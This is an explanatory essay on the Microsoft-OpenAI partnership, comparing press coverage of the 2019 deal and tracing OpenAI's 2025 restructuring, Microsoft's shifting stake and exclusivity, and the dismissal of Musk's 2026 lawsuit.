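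Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would rent computing power only from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also became OpenAI's "preferred partner" for selling new technology, a weaker commitment because a preferred partner is the first choice but not necessarily the only one. In a joint press release, the companies added that they would build new supercomputing technology together and that OpenAI would move its existing services to Azure (Microsoft, 2019).

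Both statements omitted how much of OpenAI LP Microsoft would own, what cap applied to its profits, and when it would pay the $1 billion.

### Two accounts of the deal

The press release's headline announced an "exclusive computing partnership". The $1 billion first appeared in the line below, after the companies' "shared values of trustworthiness and empowerment". TechCrunch led with the money in its headline, "Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI in new multiyear partnership", which didn't mention the values. The word "invests" was accurate this time because OpenAI LP could pay a return.

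TechCrunch's headline took the phrase "multiyear partnership" from the press release but left out "exclusive". That word was more revealing, because a laboratory that had set out to be independent of commercial pressure had agreed to rely on one company's computers. A newcomer could not have learned from the headline that OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, or why the deal might be controversial.

Two days later, *Fortune* published Jeremy Kahn's 2019 article about that conflict, under a headline about how OpenAI "Got Into Bed With Microsoft". Kahn quoted the founding promise about financial return and then described the "very different OpenAI" that had accepted Microsoft's money. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn that anyone who had believed in the founders' charitable purpose had been fooling themselves. Recht also wondered what Microsoft stood to gain, since it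 already had a respected research laboratory.

Kahn also emailed questions to Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's chairman, and learned several things that the companies had not announced:

- Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in OpenAI LP.
- It was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it up.
- It was not part of the first round of investors, so the cap of 100 did not apply to it. OpenAI would not disclose the cap that did.

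Kahn also noticed that some of the $1 billion might return to Microsoft as payment for Azure. Brockman saw no contradiction between the deal and OpenAI's founding ideas. He said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and would refuse if licensing it went against its mission. His answer on licensing was reasonable, but it did not address OpenAI's dependence on Azure.

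Kahn reported the deal sceptically, testing it against an earlier promise and an outside critic's view, but made mistakes. Kahn wrote that OpenAI "had been endowed with $1 billion" in 2015, although donors had only promised that sum and gave far less. Kahn also called Azure OpenAI's "preferred platform", when the agreement made it the exclusive one. *Fortune* had two days to prepare the article, while TechCrunch published on the day of the announcement. A fairer test would compare Kahn's article with the full text of TechCrunch's.

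### The end of the cap

OpenAI kept the capped-profit structure for more than six years. On 5 May 2025, it announced that it would switch to what Altman called "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". In a letter OpenAI (2025) published, Altman explained that the cap had made sense when one organisation seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI now needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually need trillions.

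The first part of this explanation is only partly convincing. If competition made enormous profits less likely, investors would lose less to a high cap and have less reason to want it removed. Chan Loui had made a similar point the month before, arguing that investors who cared about a hundredfold limit must expect to make far more than a trillion dollars. An innocent explanation is also possible, since OpenAI had expected to give later investors lower caps, which they could reach much sooner, and ordinary shares are simpler to value and sell.

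An earlier version of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI dropped that part after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. California's attorney general later told Fortune (2025) that the state had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and prioritize safety.

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. The foundation still controls the company but now holds ordinary shares in it, initially about 26% of the total.

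This changed what the nonprofit could expect to receive. Under the cap, it would have received everything above an investor's limit and nothing from that investor's stake below it. With ordinary shares, it gains from any growth in the company's value but has lost its claim to the excess. In the earlier example, an investor whose $10 million grew to $3 billion would now keep all of it. The nonprofit is much better off if OpenAI is merely very successful, but could be much worse off if returns reach the extreme levels for which OpenAI created the cap.

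### Microsoft's stake and its lost exclusivity

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the reorganisation. OpenAI (2025) valued that stake at roughly $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), a commentary on Microsoft's quarterly report, puts its total funding commitment at $13 billion, up from the original $1 billion. Microsoft had paid $11.8 billion of that by 31 March 2026.

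The stake was therefore worth more than ten times what Microsoft had paid for it. Kahn's 2019 warning that OpenAI could make one of the world's richest companies "much richer still" had come true. A cap of 100 times would have been far too high to limit that gain. Microsoft's actual cap was secret in 2019, so it is harder to know whether the old structure would eventually have sent any of the money to the nonprofit.

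While the value of Microsoft's stake rose, its special rights shrank.

| | July 2019 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Azure is OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider | Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |
| Selling OpenAI's technology | Microsoft is the preferred partner | Developers' direct access to OpenAI's models stays exclusive to Azure until AGI | Microsoft gives up its exclusive right to sell the models |

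Microsoft had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business. Fortune reported that the October agreement also removed a restriction on raising capital from the 2019 partnership. OpenAI had created OpenAI LP to attract money, but the restriction in its first major deal made raising it harder.

The companies announced the latest changes on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) presented them as a way to simplify the partnership and give both sides more flexibility. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusivity, which let OpenAI pursue deals with competitors such as Amazon, and that OpenAI gave up its share of the revenue from OpenAI products Microsoft resold.

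### Musk's lawsuit

Jury selection in Musk's case against OpenAI began on the same day. Musk had sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a commercial business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. Goldman reported that the suit asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust.

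On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that the jurors never had to consider whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust.

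The verdict settled when Musk should have sued, but not whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, the question Kahn had raised in 2019. OpenAI had publicly announced OpenAI LP and the Microsoft investment that year, and TechCrunch's headlines reported both. That does not mean the jurors relied on press coverage, and Musk's complaint also concerned later events.

Musk dismissed the result as "a calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested an appeal would be difficult. Whether Musk sued in time was a question of fact, and she found "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.
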